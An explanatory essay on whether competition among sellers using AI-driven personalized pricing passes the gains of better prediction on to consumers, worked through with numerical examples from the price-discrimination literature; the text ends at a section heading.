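# Does competition among AI-equipped sellers return the gains of better prediction to consumers?

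## What do sellers gain by predicting their customers?

Personalized pricing means charging each customer a price based on a prediction about that customer. Sellers have long charged different people different prices. Students and pensioners get discounts, airlines have varied their fares by computer for decades, and shops send coupons to members of their loyalty schemes. But sellers can now know much more about each customer. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, list location, income, browsing and purchase history and social media posts among the data that firms hold on individuals. They expect AI to make sellers' predictions of each customer's preferences increasingly accurate, though perhaps never perfect. Sellers rarely advertise personalized pricing, and to avoid a backlash they often present a personal price as a discount sent by email or through an app.

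Algorithmic pricing is a wider term, which Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024) define in *Algorithmic Pricing* as "the use of programs to automate the setting of prices". Such a program may vary prices by hour, by customer, by both or by neither.

The question is who ends up with the gains when several sellers in one market can all predict their customers. The natural starting point is a seller with no rivals, because that case shows the gains that rivals would compete for.

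### The basic terms

Suppose a customer would pay at most $30 for a pair of headphones (their willingness to pay), and making one more pair costs the seller $10 (the marginal cost). At a price of $22, the customer gains $8 and the seller gains $12. Consumer surplus is the total gain to all buyers, and profit is the total gain to the seller, or industry profit if there are several sellers. The sale creates $20 of value at any price the customer accepts, and the price only determines how the two sides split it. At $35, the customer doesn't buy and the $20 is lost.

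Under uniform pricing, a seller charges every customer the same price. Economists call most departures from it price discrimination, a term they have trouble defining. In the survey *Price Discrimination*, Varian (1987) prefers George Stigler's definition, under which a seller discriminates when it sells similar goods at different ratios of price to marginal cost. A higher price that only covers a higher cost therefore doesn't count. According to Varian, discrimination works only if the seller has some market power, a way to sort its customers, and a way to stop those who pay less from reselling to the others.

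The usual classification of price discrimination into three degrees comes from Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In first-degree discrimination, the seller charges each buyer the most they would pay for each unit, which is personalized pricing with perfect prediction. In second-degree discrimination, the price depends on how much a person buys, but everyone is offered the same price schedule, as with bulk discounts. In third-degree discrimination, the seller sets one price per group, such as students. Most real personalized pricing is third-degree discrimination with very small groups.

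### Creating value and extracting it

A prediction can increase the total gains from trade, or it can help the seller take more of the existing gains. Pigou found the same distinction in railway freight rates. Some people wanted rates based on the cost of the service, so that shipping strawberries would cost more than shipping coal because strawberries need refrigeration and fast trains. Others wanted rates based on the value of the service to the shipper, so that shippers who could bear higher rates would pay more.

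Cost-of-service prediction is common in business. A bakery that forecasts tomorrow's demand throws away less bread, and a lender that spots likely defaulters loses less money. Spann and colleagues cite research on Uber, where surge pricing matched riders with drivers in real time. They also describe a chain of gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums that used to change its prices only twice a year because printing tags and setting prices took so much labor. The managers knew this was too slow to keep up with seasons and tastes. Electronic shelf labels made frequent price changes cheap.

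The problem is that sellers can use the same data to plan production and to identify customers who would pay more. A grocer can use purchase records to work out how many loaves to bake, and also which customers would accept a higher price.

### One seller, no rivals

Suppose a single seller has no production cost, and its customers' willingness to pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 could stand for $100. At a price *p*, everyone willing to pay more than *p* buys. That is a share 1 − *p* of the customers, so profit is *p*(1 − *p*). The best uniform price is 0.5, which earns 0.25, while prices of 0.4 and 0.6 each earn 0.24.

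Half the customers buy at the price of 0.5. Their values average 0.75, so they keep 0.25 each on average, and consumer surplus is half of 0.25, or 0.125. The other half don't buy, although serving them would cost nothing. Their values average 0.25, so the lost surplus is also 0.125. Together with the seller's profit of 0.25, these add up to 0.5, the most surplus this market could produce.

If the seller can predict each customer's value perfectly, everyone buys and pays exactly what the product is worth to them. Profit rises to 0.5 and consumer surplus falls to 0. No trade is lost because, as Varian explains, a seller that can take the whole gain from each sale will make every sale that produces a gain. Half of the extra 0.25 in profit comes from people who previously bought nothing, and the other half is surplus that existing buyers used to keep.

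Those people had something to lose because uniform pricing let them pay less than the product was worth to them. A customer who values the product at 0.9 pays only 0.5 because the seller can't tell that customer from one who values it at 0.5. The 0.4 that the customer keeps is an information rent, a gain that a buyer or seller keeps because it knows something that the other side or a rival does not. Perfect prediction eliminates these rents.

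When better prediction creates value, consumers can gain even if the seller is a monopolist. Suppose each unit costs 0.2 to supply and better forecasting removes this cost. The best uniform price falls from 0.6 to 0.5, while profit rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and consumer surplus from 0.08 to 0.125. The seller passes on half of the saving per unit because a lower cost makes extra sales more profitable.

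### Coarser predictions

Between one price for all and one price each, there is a lot of room. Suppose the seller, again with no costs, can only place each customer in one of several equal bands of willingness to pay. With two bands it still charges 0.5 to the upper half. In the lower half it charges 0.25, and half of those people buy. Repeating the sum for finer bands gives this:

| Bands | Profit | Consumer surplus | Lost trade |
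|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform price) | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.361 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.391 | 0.102 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| Perfect prediction | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

With *n* bands, consumer surplus is (4*n* − 3)/8*n*². A rough prediction helps buyers here because it brings in people whom the uniform price shut out, but a fine one hurts them. Pigou observed that third-degree discrimination approaches first-degree discrimination as the number of separate markets grows. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) states the common view for today's markets, that more personalised prices generally move more welfare from consumers to suppliers.

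This result depends heavily on bringing in new buyers. If one town has 100 people whose values are spread evenly from $0 to $10, and another has 120 people whose values are spread evenly from $0 to $12, the best single price is $5.50. The seller sells 110 units, for a profit of $605 and consumer surplus of $312.50. If it can tell the towns apart, it charges $5 in the first and $6 in the second, and still sells 110 units. Profit rises to $610 and consumer surplus falls to $305, because some units have moved from people who valued them more to people who valued them less. This is Pigou's case, and the loss is small, but no additional sales offset it.

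### The limits of price discrimination

The bands above sort people by how much they would pay, but customers can be grouped in other ways. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) considered every possible grouping of a monopolist's customers. They found that any split between buyers and seller can occur as long as consumer surplus isn't negative, profit is at least as high as under the best uniform price, and the two together don't exceed the total value available.

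Those conditions must hold because nobody buys at a price above their value, and the seller can always ignore the grouping and charge every group the old uniform price, which earns the old profit. In the market with values from 0 to 1, profit is therefore at least 0.25, profit and consumer surplus together are at most 0.5, and consumer surplus is between 0 and 0.25.

The surprising part is that buyers can actually reach the 0.25. The 2013 working-paper version by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) has an example with five kinds of customer, who value a costless product at $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. Scale it up to 225 customers, 45 of each kind. The best uniform price is $3, which sells 135 units, for a profit of $405 and consumer surplus of $135. Now put the same people into three groups:

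| Group | Value $1 | Value $2 | Value $3 | Value $4 | Value $5 | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | $1 | $81 |
| B | 0 | 36 | 24 | 24 | 24 | $2 | $216 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | $3 | $108 |

Everyone buys, profit is still $405, and consumer surplus has doubled to $270. Group A has so many $1 customers that a price of $1 earns $81, the same as a price of $3, which would sell to 27 people. The seller therefore has no reason to charge group A more than $1. Moving a few of the richer customers out of group A would make the $1 price strictly better for the seller, and buyers would lose very little.

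The worst outcome for buyers also depends on how the seller breaks ties. Buyers can be grouped so that, within each group, every price that matches some member's value earns the same profit. If the seller picks the lowest such price in each group, buyers get the best possible outcome. If it picks the highest, they get nothing, and much of the trade disappears. In the 0-to-1 market, picking the highest price leaves profit of 0.25, consumer surplus of 0 and 0.25 in lost gains from trade, which is worse for buyers and for the economy than no prediction.

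*A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) gives counterexamples to a proposition supporting the theorem, which had claimed that a grouping with one fixed price per group can reproduce any outcome. The theorem's range of surplus and profit survives the correction. *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown* (Tekdir, 2026) adds that the 0.25 ceiling on consumer surplus applies to evenly spread values. Another market with values between 0 and 1 gives consumers about 0.35 at the same profit, without any grouping.

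### Who draws the groups?

So prediction need not hurt buyers, even when the seller has no rivals. But the theorem covers only what groupings could do, and a seller that controls its own data has no motive to choose one that helps buyers. It would rather sort them into narrow bands by what they would pay. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of an internet company that holds data on many consumers. If the company sells the data to producers, it has an incentive to sell as much detail as it can. If it wants to help consumers, perhaps under pressure from a regulator, it would provide something like groups A, B and C. Even then, three people who all value the product at $5 may pay $1, $2 and $3, depending on which group chance put them in, and anyone who can influence their own placement has reason to hide what they would pay.

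Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination*, study what happens when customers choose their own group and the seller sets a price for each group. Suppose 60 people value a product at $2 and 40 value it at $1. The best uniform price is $2, which earns $120 and leaves buyers no surplus. Now suppose 40 of the richer customers join the 40 poorer ones. The seller earns $80 from this mixed group at either price, so it can charge $1, while the other 20 people still pay $2. None of those 20 gains by switching, because with one more richer member the mixed group would bring in $82 at a price of $2 and only $81 at $1, so the seller would charge $2. Profit is still $120, but consumer surplus rises from zero to $40. Kuang and colleagues prove that in every stable arrangement of this kind, profit stays at its uniform-price level and no customers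 end up worse off. The result requires customers who can move freely between groups and who understand how their move would affect the price.

In the theorem, the seller could in principle learn exactly what each customer would pay. *Good Data and Bad Data* (Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh, 2025) assumes instead that some guesswork always remains, because people who look identical in the data still differ in what they would pay. In a broad class of markets, more data then always hurts consumers and lowers total surplus, whatever the seller already knows. These are markets where the customer types' demand curves are shifted or stretched copies of one well-behaved curve and their best prices lie fairly close together, as in the two towns. Other demand curves give the opposite result, and in many markets more data sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

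it's worth $9, a shopper may think, and no purchase record will contain that thought. Such gaps in the data leave buyers some of their information rent, but they don't make extra data harmless.

### The yardstick

Here, the gains from prediction count as returned to consumers if consumer surplus is higher than it would be if the same sellers charged uniform prices. Where prediction has also cut the sellers' costs, the comparison is with uniform prices at the old costs. By this measure, the two-band seller above returns some of the gains, since consumer surplus is 0.156, compared with 0.125 under a uniform price. The three-band seller leaves consumer surplus unchanged at 0.125, and sellers with four or more bands keep all the gains and take some of the surplus buyers had before.

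This standard is modest, because consumers can meet it even when the seller keeps most of the increase. With two bands, for example, profit rises by twice as much as consumer surplus. The standard also counts only total consumer surplus, so it can hide losses to some customers. With three bands, the top third of customers pay 0.67 instead of 0.5, and their loss exactly cancels the gains of customers in the lower bands.

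The effect of price discrimination on consumers is hard to measure because nobody observes willingness to pay directly. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) shows that prices and quantities from before and after a monopolist divides its market are enough to bound the change in consumer surplus, and in some cases to determine whether it rose or fell. Competition also changes what a seller gains from prediction, since a seller that charges a customer their full willingness to pay may lose that customer to a rival.

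## Does rivalry return the gains when all sellers predict equally well?

If a shop has no rivals and knows a customer would pay $30 for headphones, it can charge $30. But if a shop across the road sells a similar pair for $20, the first shop needs to know how much more the customer likes its pair than the rival's.

Thisse and Vives (1988), in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, analyzed competition between two sellers that can both set a price for each customer. They studied geographical pricing, where a seller knows each buyer's address and can set a price for it. Other economists have since treated the address as a stand-in for taste, and Rhodes and Zhou call the model a building block for much of the later work on data and privacy.

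### Two sellers on a line

In a simple model, sellers A and B are at the left and right ends of a street of length 1. Customers live at evenly spaced points along it. Each wants one unit and values a product at 3 minus the distance to its seller, so a customer 0.2 from the left end values A's product at 2.8 and B's at 2.2. The distance can be physical, or it can measure how badly a product fits the customer's taste. Neither seller has any costs.

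Under uniform pricing, if A charges *a* and B charges *b*, the customer at *x* gains 3 − *x* − *a* from A and 2 + *x* − *b* from B. These gains are equal at *x* = (1 + *b* − *a*)/2, and everyone to the left of that point buys from A. A's profit is therefore *a*(1 + *b* − *a*)/2, which is highest at *a* = (1 + *b*)/2. B's best price is likewise *b* = (1 + *a*)/2, so the only prices that neither seller wants to change are *a* = *b* = 1. Each seller earns 0.5. The average customer lives 0.25 from the nearer seller and values its product at 2.75, so consumer surplus is 2.75 − 1 = 1.75.

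Now suppose both sellers know where everyone lives. If A asked the customer at 0.2 for a price of 1, B could win the sale by offering 0.3, because the customer would gain 1.9 from B and only 1.8 from A. A would have to lower its price, and B could then lower its own again. But B can't profitably charge less than its cost of 0, and at that price the customer would gain 2.2. A can match that gain by charging 0.6, so it makes the sale at that price.

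The same reasoning gives a price of |1 − 2*x*| for the customer at *x*. Prices run from 1 at the ends to 0 in the middle and average 0.5. Nobody pays more than before. Each seller's profit falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while consumer surplus rises from 1.75 to 2.25. Customers still buy from the nearer seller, so total surplus stays at 2.75 and consumers gain what the sellers lose.

The reason is poaching, which means offering a low price to customers who would otherwise prefer a rival. Under uniform pricing, A can only win the customer at 0.7 by cutting its price for everyone, including nearby customers who would have bought anyway. This makes poaching expensive and keeps prices up. Personalized pricing lets A offer a low price at 0.7 without lowering its price at 0.1. B can do the same to A, so each has to lower prices to keep its own customers.

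Stole's survey *Price Discrimination and Competition* (2007) compares this with one company that owns both shops. The company's best uniform price is 2.5, which leaves consumers a surplus of 0.25. With personalized prices, it charges everyone their full value, between 2.5 and 3, and leaves them no surplus. So the same data that helps customers when the shops compete hurts them when the shops merge. Personalized prices also vary more under competition, from 0 to 1, so a wide spread of prices is not evidence that sellers are exploiting anyone.

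### The second-best rule

The line is a special case of a rule that Houba, Motchenkova and Wang (2022), in *Personalized Pricing, Competition and Welfare*, state for any number of sellers. The most a seller can offer a customer is the value of its product to that customer minus the cost of supplying it. The seller that can offer the most makes the sale, at a price that leaves the customer as well off as buying from the second-best seller at cost. The winner's margin therefore equals the difference between the most it could offer and the most the second-best seller could offer.

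Suppose a customer values seller A's headphones at $30 and seller B's at $27, and a pair costs A $10 and B $12. By selling at cost, A could give the customer a surplus of $20 and B could give $15. A wins the sale at a price of $15, makes $5, and leaves the customer with a surplus of $15. If B had nothing worthwhile to offer, the customer's only alternative would be to buy nothing, and A could charge the full $30.

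A's margin doesn't depend on how much the customer values headphones in general. If both pairs were worth $100 more to the customer, the price would still be $15. Sellers of identical products therefore earn nothing from prediction. If two shops sell the same pair at the same cost, each customer's second-best option is as good as their best one, and the price falls to cost however much the shops know.

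Extra sellers help customers by improving their second-best option. If each customer's values for the various products are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are no costs, a single seller makes 0.5 per customer on average and the customer keeps nothing. With two sellers, the seller who wins the customer makes 0.33 on average and the customer keeps 0.33. With nine, the winning seller makes 0.10 and the customer keeps 0.80.

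### Why sellers personalize anyway

On the line, both sellers would be better off without personalized prices, so it isn't obvious that they would use them. To find out, suppose that only A personalizes, while B posts a single price *q* that A sees before making its offers. Li, Wang and Nault (2023) explain in *Is Personalized Pricing Profitable When Firms Can Differentiate?* that this order is usually assumed because a regular price is slow to change, while a seller can easily adjust targeted offers.

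A can win the customer at *x* with any price below 1 − 2*x* + *q*, so it sells to everyone left of (1 + *q*)/2. B keeps (1 − *q*)/2 of the customers and earns *q*(1 − *q*)/2, which is highest at *q* = 0.5. B then sells to a quarter of the street and earns 1/8. A sells to the other three quarters at prices of 1.5 − 2*x* and earns 9/16.

| Who personalizes | A's profit | B's profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
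|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Only A | 9/16 | 1/8 | 2.00 | 2.69 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 2.75 |

If B charges a uniform price, A earns 9/16 by personalizing and 1/2 by not. If B personalizes, A earns 1/4 by personalizing and 1/8 by not. Personalizing is better for A either way, and by symmetry for B too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sellers personalize and each earns half of what it would if neither did. An agreement to keep prices uniform would double their profits at the expense of their customers.

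Consumers as a group gain even when only A personalizes, but some lose. Customers on the quarter of the street nearest A pay more than the old price of 1, up to 1.5 for the customer next door to A. A's offers also draw some customers away from B who would prefer B's product at equal prices, which reduces total surplus by 0.06.

The result depends on who moves first. *On the strategic choice of spatial price policy* reverses the order, so the personalizing seller commits to its prices first and the uniform seller responds. The outcome then depends on how much customers value the product. If they value it only a little, there are two stable outcomes, one where both sellers charge uniform prices and one where both personalize. Having the personalizing seller move first seems less realistic for targeted offers, because a seller can send them after seeing a rival's posted price.

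Whether sellers personalize prices also depends on what the system costs. On the line, personalizing adds 1/16 to a seller's profit if the rival is uniform and 1/8 if the rival personalizes. If the system costs more than 1/8, neither seller buys it, and if it costs less than 1/16, both do. Between the two, each seller buys it only if it expects the other to. Cheaper prediction should therefore lead both sellers to personalize in more markets. Li and colleagues add that when personalized pricing is cheap, sellers may also make their products more alike, which lowers profits further. But if sellers have to choose a pricing system before they position their products, neither adopts personalized pricing, even for free, because its rival would respond by making its product more similar.

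A seller whose product is much better than its rival's can earn more when both personalize prices. Suppose customers on the street value A's product at 4 minus the distance, and B's at 3 minus the distance as before. With uniform prices, A charges 1.33 and earns 0.89, while B charges 0.67 and earns 0.22. If both personalize, A wins every customer and earns 1, while B earns nothing. Consumer surplus still rises, from 2.28 to 2.5, but the third of customers closest to A pay more. Houba and colleagues find more generally that the more efficient seller can gain when both personalize, but the less efficient one never does. That may be one reason a market leader would push for personalized pricing.

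### When sellers want to charge the same people more

On the line, B would like to poach the customers who are loyal to A, so the two sellers disagree about which customers should get the lower price. A group of customers is strong for a seller if the seller's best price to that group is higher than to the other group, whatever the rival charges, and weak if it is lower. *Third-Degree Price Discrimination in Oligopoly* (Corts 1998) shows that when one seller's strong group is the other's weak group, price discrimination can either lower every price in the market or raise every price.

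A made-up example shows why. Suppose each seller's best price to its strong group is $6 plus half the rival's price, and its best price to its weak group is $3 plus half the rival's price. With separate prices for the two groups, each group is offered $10 by the seller it favors and $8 by the other. A seller with a single price will compromise between the two formulas, ending up closer to the one for the group that matters more to its profit.

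If the strong group matters most, the compromise might be $5.50 plus half the rival's price. Both sellers then charge $11, and separate prices are lower for everyone. If the weak group matters most, the compromise might be $3.50 plus half the rival's price. Both then charge $7, and separate prices are higher for everyone. In that case, each seller had kept its uniform price low to attract the rival's customers, and discrimination lets it charge its own customers more. These two cases are extremes, but with straight-line demand curves and symmetric sellers, the uniform price always lies between the two separate prices, so some customers gain and others lose.

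When the sellers agree about which customers should pay more, discrimination usually raises their profits. Stole cites Armstrong and Vickers (2001), who found that profits rise and consumer surplus falls when competition is intense enough. Suppose two kinds of customer live on the street in equal numbers. The easygoing ones lose 1 per unit of distance, as before, and the picky ones lose 2. The best uniform price is 1.33. If the sellers can tell the two kinds apart but don't know anyone's address, they charge the easygoing customers 1 and the picky ones 2, or 1.50 on average. Every customer still buys from the nearer seller, so the sellers gain exactly what the consumers lose.

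If the sellers also learn the addresses, the second-best rule applies and the average price falls to 0.75. Knowing how picky people are helps the sellers because both want to charge the picky ones more, but knowing which seller each person prefers hurts them because each can then offer lower prices to people who prefer its rival. The effect of data on prices therefore depends on the kind of data as well as the amount.

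*Competitive Coupon Targeting* (Shaffer and Zhang, 1994) models sellers on a line who can print coupons in newspapers, where the more price-sensitive customers pick them out, or mail them to chosen households. Newspaper coupons increase profits by letting sellers raise the regular price for people who don't bother with coupons. Mailed coupons go to people who might switch brands, and profits fall.

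For example, suppose everyone on our street uses coupons and mailing one costs 0.2. Each seller keeps its regular price at 1 and offers coupons worth 0.4, which is enough to tempt the customers between 0.3 and 0.7, the waverers. A seller mails a coupon to each of its rival's waverers with probability 0.6, and to each of its own with probability 2/3 to keep them. Its profit falls from 0.5 to 0.38. Sellers don't raise the regular price to compensate, because a higher price would expose more of their customers to the rival's coupons. If mailing were free, sellers would mail coupons to all of their own waverers, but profits would fall slightly further, to 0.375.

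*Competitive Price Targeting with Smartphone Coupons* (Dubé, Fang and colleagues, 2016) provides some evidence that competition can either shrink or increase sellers' gains from targeting. The researchers sent randomized ticket discounts to 18,000 phone users near two rival cinemas in a large Asian city, and used the responses to estimate what each cinema would charge. Either cinema could gain by targeting people near its rival, but the gains shrank when both did it, because each discounted heavily to people near the other. With targeting by past visits, both cinemas wanted to charge recent moviegoers more, so the gains were larger when both targeted than when only one did.

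Neither kind of targeting pushed the cinemas' estimated profits below the uniform-price level, so there was no prisoner's dilemma. The model on the line is right about the direction of the effect for location data but overstates how badly sellers do. The study also shows why a company can misjudge personalized pricing by testing it while its rival's prices stay the same. On our street, A would earn 1 by personalizing if B kept its price at 1, but A earns 9/16 once B cuts its price to 0.5.

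### When most customers are in the middle

The result that nobody pays more depends on customers being evenly spaced. Rhodes and Zhou point out that if more of them live near the middle, the uniform price is lower, because a small price cut wins more customers. The uniform price equals 1 divided by the density of customers at the midpoint. Personalized prices don't change, because they depend only on where each customer lives.

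If the density of customers rises linearly from 0 at each end of the street to 2 in the middle, the uniform price is 0.5. Personalized prices still run from 1 at the ends to 0 in the middle. The quarter of customers who are within 0.25 of either end therefore pay more than the uniform price, and the rest pay less. Customers at the very ends, who most prefer one seller, pay twice as much. The average price falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and consumer surplus rises from 2.17 to 2.33.

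This is probably closer to most real markets than the even street, because few people are devoted to one brand of detergent or one taxi app. Competition then still returns the gains to consumers as a group, but partly at the expense of loyal customers. Rhodes and Zhou show that consumers gain in total for a broad class of markets in which everyone buys from some seller, though the result may differ when many people buy nothing.

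### When both sellers make the same mistakes

Real predictions are imperfect. Houba and colleagues describe a model by Liu and Serfes (2004) in which sellers can only sort customers into groups along the line. When the data are very rough, sellers prefer uniform pricing. When the data are precise enough, they end up price discriminating, as in Thisse and Vives's model, and every price is below the uniform one.

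But errors can also matter if both sellers make the same ones. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) studies two sellers of an identical product. Each can charge a high price or a discounted one, and each uses an algorithm to guess which customers need the discount to buy. Similar training data or a shared supplier makes the algorithms' errors similar.

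Suppose two sellers each use an algorithm that is right about 80% of customers. If the algorithms' errors are independent, both sellers wrongly refuse the discount to 4% of the customers who can't pay the high price, and those customers buy nothing. If the algorithms are identical, the figure is 20%. Identical algorithms also leave 80% of the customers who can pay the high price facing two high prices, compared with 64% when errors are independent. Jo and colleagues prove that consumers do worse the more closely the errors match, as long as both sellers follow their algorithms. When customers are quick to take the cheaper offer, the sellers prefer matching errors and will sometimes choose a less accurate algorithm to get them.

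The result depends largely on the model's assumption that sellers choose between two fixed prices. If sellers offered identical products and could set any price, one could undercut a rival's high price by a cent and win every customer who compares the two, whatever mistakes the algorithms make. The result fits markets where discounts come in fixed steps and some customers don't compare prices. Jo and colleagues give the example of Uber and Lyft, which each send discounts to selected riders.

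## When do equally informed rivals keep the gains?

On the street, everyone bought from one of the two shops, whatever the prices. In many real markets, some people look at the prices and buy nothing. Rhodes and Zhou modeled this with any number of sellers and a wide range of tastes. They found that the effect of personalized pricing depends on market coverage, the share of potential customers who buy from some seller. Personalized pricing helps consumers and hurts sellers when coverage is high, and does the opposite when coverage is low.

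### Who pays more and who pays less

A customer gets their favorite product at the market price under uniform pricing, while the second-best rule under personalized pricing leaves them as well off as if they had bought their second favorite at cost.

Suppose two shops sell different headphones that cost them $10 a pair, and both charge $18 under uniform pricing. Here are five customers who all like A's pair better:

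| Value of A | Value of B | Surplus at $18 | Personalized price | Surplus at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $27 | $12 | $13 | $17 |
| $60 | $57 | $42 | $13 | $47 |
| $16 | $14 | $0 (doesn't buy) | $12 | $4 |
| $30 | $15 | $12 | $25 | $5 |
| $30 | $8 | $12 | $30 | $0 |

The customers who gain see the two products as close substitutes. Those in the last two rows lose because they strongly prefer A. In the last row, B's pair is worth less to the customer than it costs to make, so A charges the full $30.

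Rhodes and Zhou point out that, contrary to common expectation, personalized pricing may not charge the rich more when sellers compete. The customer in the second row is willing to pay twice as much as the one in the first, but both pay $13, because a rich customer pays more only if they also have a stronger preference between sellers.

### When everyone buys

If everyone buys under uniform pricing, switching to personalized pricing only moves money between sellers and consumers. Consumers gain if the margin under uniform pricing is larger than the average personalized margin, which equals the average difference in value between a customer's favorite product and their second favorite.

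If a seller would lose 5% of its customers by raising its price by $1, its best margin is about $20, because the extra dollar from those who stay then offsets the lost sales. If each further dollar drove away another 5% of the remaining customers, the average gap would also be about $20, and personalized pricing would leave profits unchanged. Rhodes and Zhou assume that the rate of loss never falls as the price rises, a property called log-concavity. The average gap is then at most $20, so personalized pricing can't raise profits or make consumers as a group worse off. The even street is one example.

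The condition also holds when customers' values for two products are independent and normally distributed. If the standard deviation is $10 and everyone buys, the uniform margin is $17.72 and the average personalized margin is $11.28, so consumers gain an average of $6.44 each from personalized pricing.

The condition fails when a few customers are very devoted. Suppose four fifths of customers are only mildly attached to their favorite, with gaps that average $1, and the other fifth have gaps that average $6. Within each group, the gaps follow the exponential distribution, which has a constant rate of loss. The uniform margin is then $1.20, because a seller that raises its price mostly loses mildly attached customers. Personalized pricing raises the average margin to $2, the average gap, so profits rise by two thirds even though everyone buys. Rhodes and Zhou credit Anderson, Baik and Larson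 (2023) with a general proof of this reversal.

### When some people don't buy

The exponential distribution is useful for studying coverage because it is a boundary case of the condition. With full coverage, personalized pricing changes neither total profit nor consumer surplus under this distribution, so any effect must come from incomplete coverage.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each customer's values for the two products are independent draws from an exponential distribution that starts at 0 and averages 1. The uniform price is 1, and about 40% of customers buy nothing because they value both products at less than 1. Industry profit is 0.60 and consumer surplus is 0.67.

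With personalized prices, all customers buy, up from 60%. The average gap between a customer's two values is 1, so the average price is the same as before. Profit therefore rises to 1.00, and consumer surplus falls to 0.50.

The new buyers value their favorite product at 0.58 on average and pay 0.32, so they gain 0.26. But the customers who were already buying now pay 1.45 on average instead of 1, and in total they lose more than twice as much as the new buyers gain.

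If every value is 1 higher, the uniform price is still 1, but now everybody buys. Consumer surplus is 1.5 and profit is 1 with or without personalized prices.

*Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argues mainly that discounts increase economic surplus by bringing in customers who wouldn't buy at the uniform price. That is true in the exponential case, where total surplus rises from 1.27 to 1.50, but sellers gain more than the whole increase, so consumer surplus falls.

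Other distributions give less extreme results. Suppose values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and vary the cost of making the product:

| Cost | Uniform price | Share who don't buy at that price | Profit, uniform | Profit, personalized | Consumer surplus, uniform | Consumer surplus, personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 17% | 0.343 | 0.333 | 0.276 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 23% | 0.294 | 0.324 | 0.221 | 0.243 |
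| 0.5 | 0.73 | 54% | 0.108 | 0.167 | 0.065 | 0.042 |

At zero cost, consumers gain and sellers lose slightly. At a cost of 0.1, both gain because the extra sales create enough value for both. At 0.5, sellers gain and consumers lose.

One reason is that sellers pass on costs differently under uniform and personalized pricing. When sellers' costs rise from 0 to 0.1, the uniform price rises by only 0.07, because sellers absorb part of the increase to keep customers. A personalized price rises by the full 0.1 as long as the customer's second choice is still worth more to them than it costs to supply, because that second choice sets the price and now costs more to supply.

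When costs are high, some customers also find only one product worth buying. At a cost of 0.5, this is true of two thirds of the people who buy at personalized prices, and they pay everything the product is worth to them. Rhodes and Zhou show that as the cost approaches the highest value anyone places on a product, each seller becomes almost a monopolist. Profit under personalized pricing is then 2 to 2.7 times what it is under uniform pricing, and consumers lose almost all the surplus they had.

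### How low does coverage have to be?

Coverage doesn't have to be very low for sellers to gain. With two sellers, Rhodes and Zhou find these tipping points for the share of people who don't buy under uniform pricing:

| Distribution of values | Sellers gain above | Consumers lose above |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme value (bell-shaped, with a long upper tail) | 11% | 18% |
| Normal | 15% | 24% |
| Uniform (evenly spread) | 18% | 29% |

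Between the two figures, both sides gain. These shares include people who wouldn't pay even the cost of the product. Nobody can count them from sales data, which show who bought but not how many others considered buying.

More sellers raise coverage, because each customer is more likely to find something they like. Rhodes and Zhou set the cost at 2 and calculate how many people don't buy at the uniform price. With values spread evenly from 0 to 5, the share is 45% with two sellers, 27% with three and 14% with four. Consumers lose only with fewer than three sellers, and sellers gain only with fewer than four. With extreme-value tastes, consumers lose with fewer than seven sellers, and sellers gain with fewer than ten. So consumers may still be worse off in a market with six sellers, which most people would call competitive.

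Rhodes and Zhou's proof that there is a single tipping point covers only two sellers and one family of distributions, which includes the uniform. In their simulations, the same pattern appears with several other distributions, with three and four sellers, and when a customer's values for the two products are correlated.

The model also assumes that each seller knows what a customer would pay for its rivals' products. This seems like a lot to know, but it doesn't change average profits or consumer surplus if the customer's values for the different products are independent. A seller that knows only the customer's value for its own product is like a bidder in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays their own bid, while a seller that knows all the values is like a bidder in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. In auction theory, the two formats raise the same average revenue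 under these conditions.

### New sellers

If personalized pricing raises profits, it should attract new sellers, and their entry could return some of the gains to consumers. Rhodes and Zhou show that personalized pricing gives newcomers the right incentive to enter. By the second-best rule, a new seller's margin on each customer it wins equals what it can offer beyond the best rival, so it earns exactly the value it adds to the market. Under uniform pricing, some of a new seller's profit comes from customers who would have been nearly as happy with a rival, so too many sellers may enter. In other markets with uniform pricing, too few enter because a new seller can't capture all the value it creates.

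If sellers keep entering until the last one just covers its entry cost, profits net of entry costs are zero under either kind of pricing, so consumers get all the remaining surplus. Since personalized pricing leads to the best number of sellers, consumers should do better with it.

This argument wrongly treats the number of sellers as if it could be a fraction. Suppose again that consumers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and production costs nothing, and that entry costs 0.2. A second seller would earn about 0.17 under either kind of pricing, so only one enters. That seller has no rivals, so its personalized prices leave consumers nothing.

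But because the number of sellers must be a whole number, personalized pricing can also leave consumers better off. If production costs 0.5 per unit and entry costs 0.06, uniform pricing supports one seller and gives consumers a surplus of 0.031, while personalized pricing supports two sellers and gives consumers 0.042. Entry is therefore a more reliable protection for consumers in markets with many small sellers than in markets with room for only one or two. Rhodes and Zhou add that collecting data may have economies of scale, which could leave the market with a single seller.

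### Captive customers

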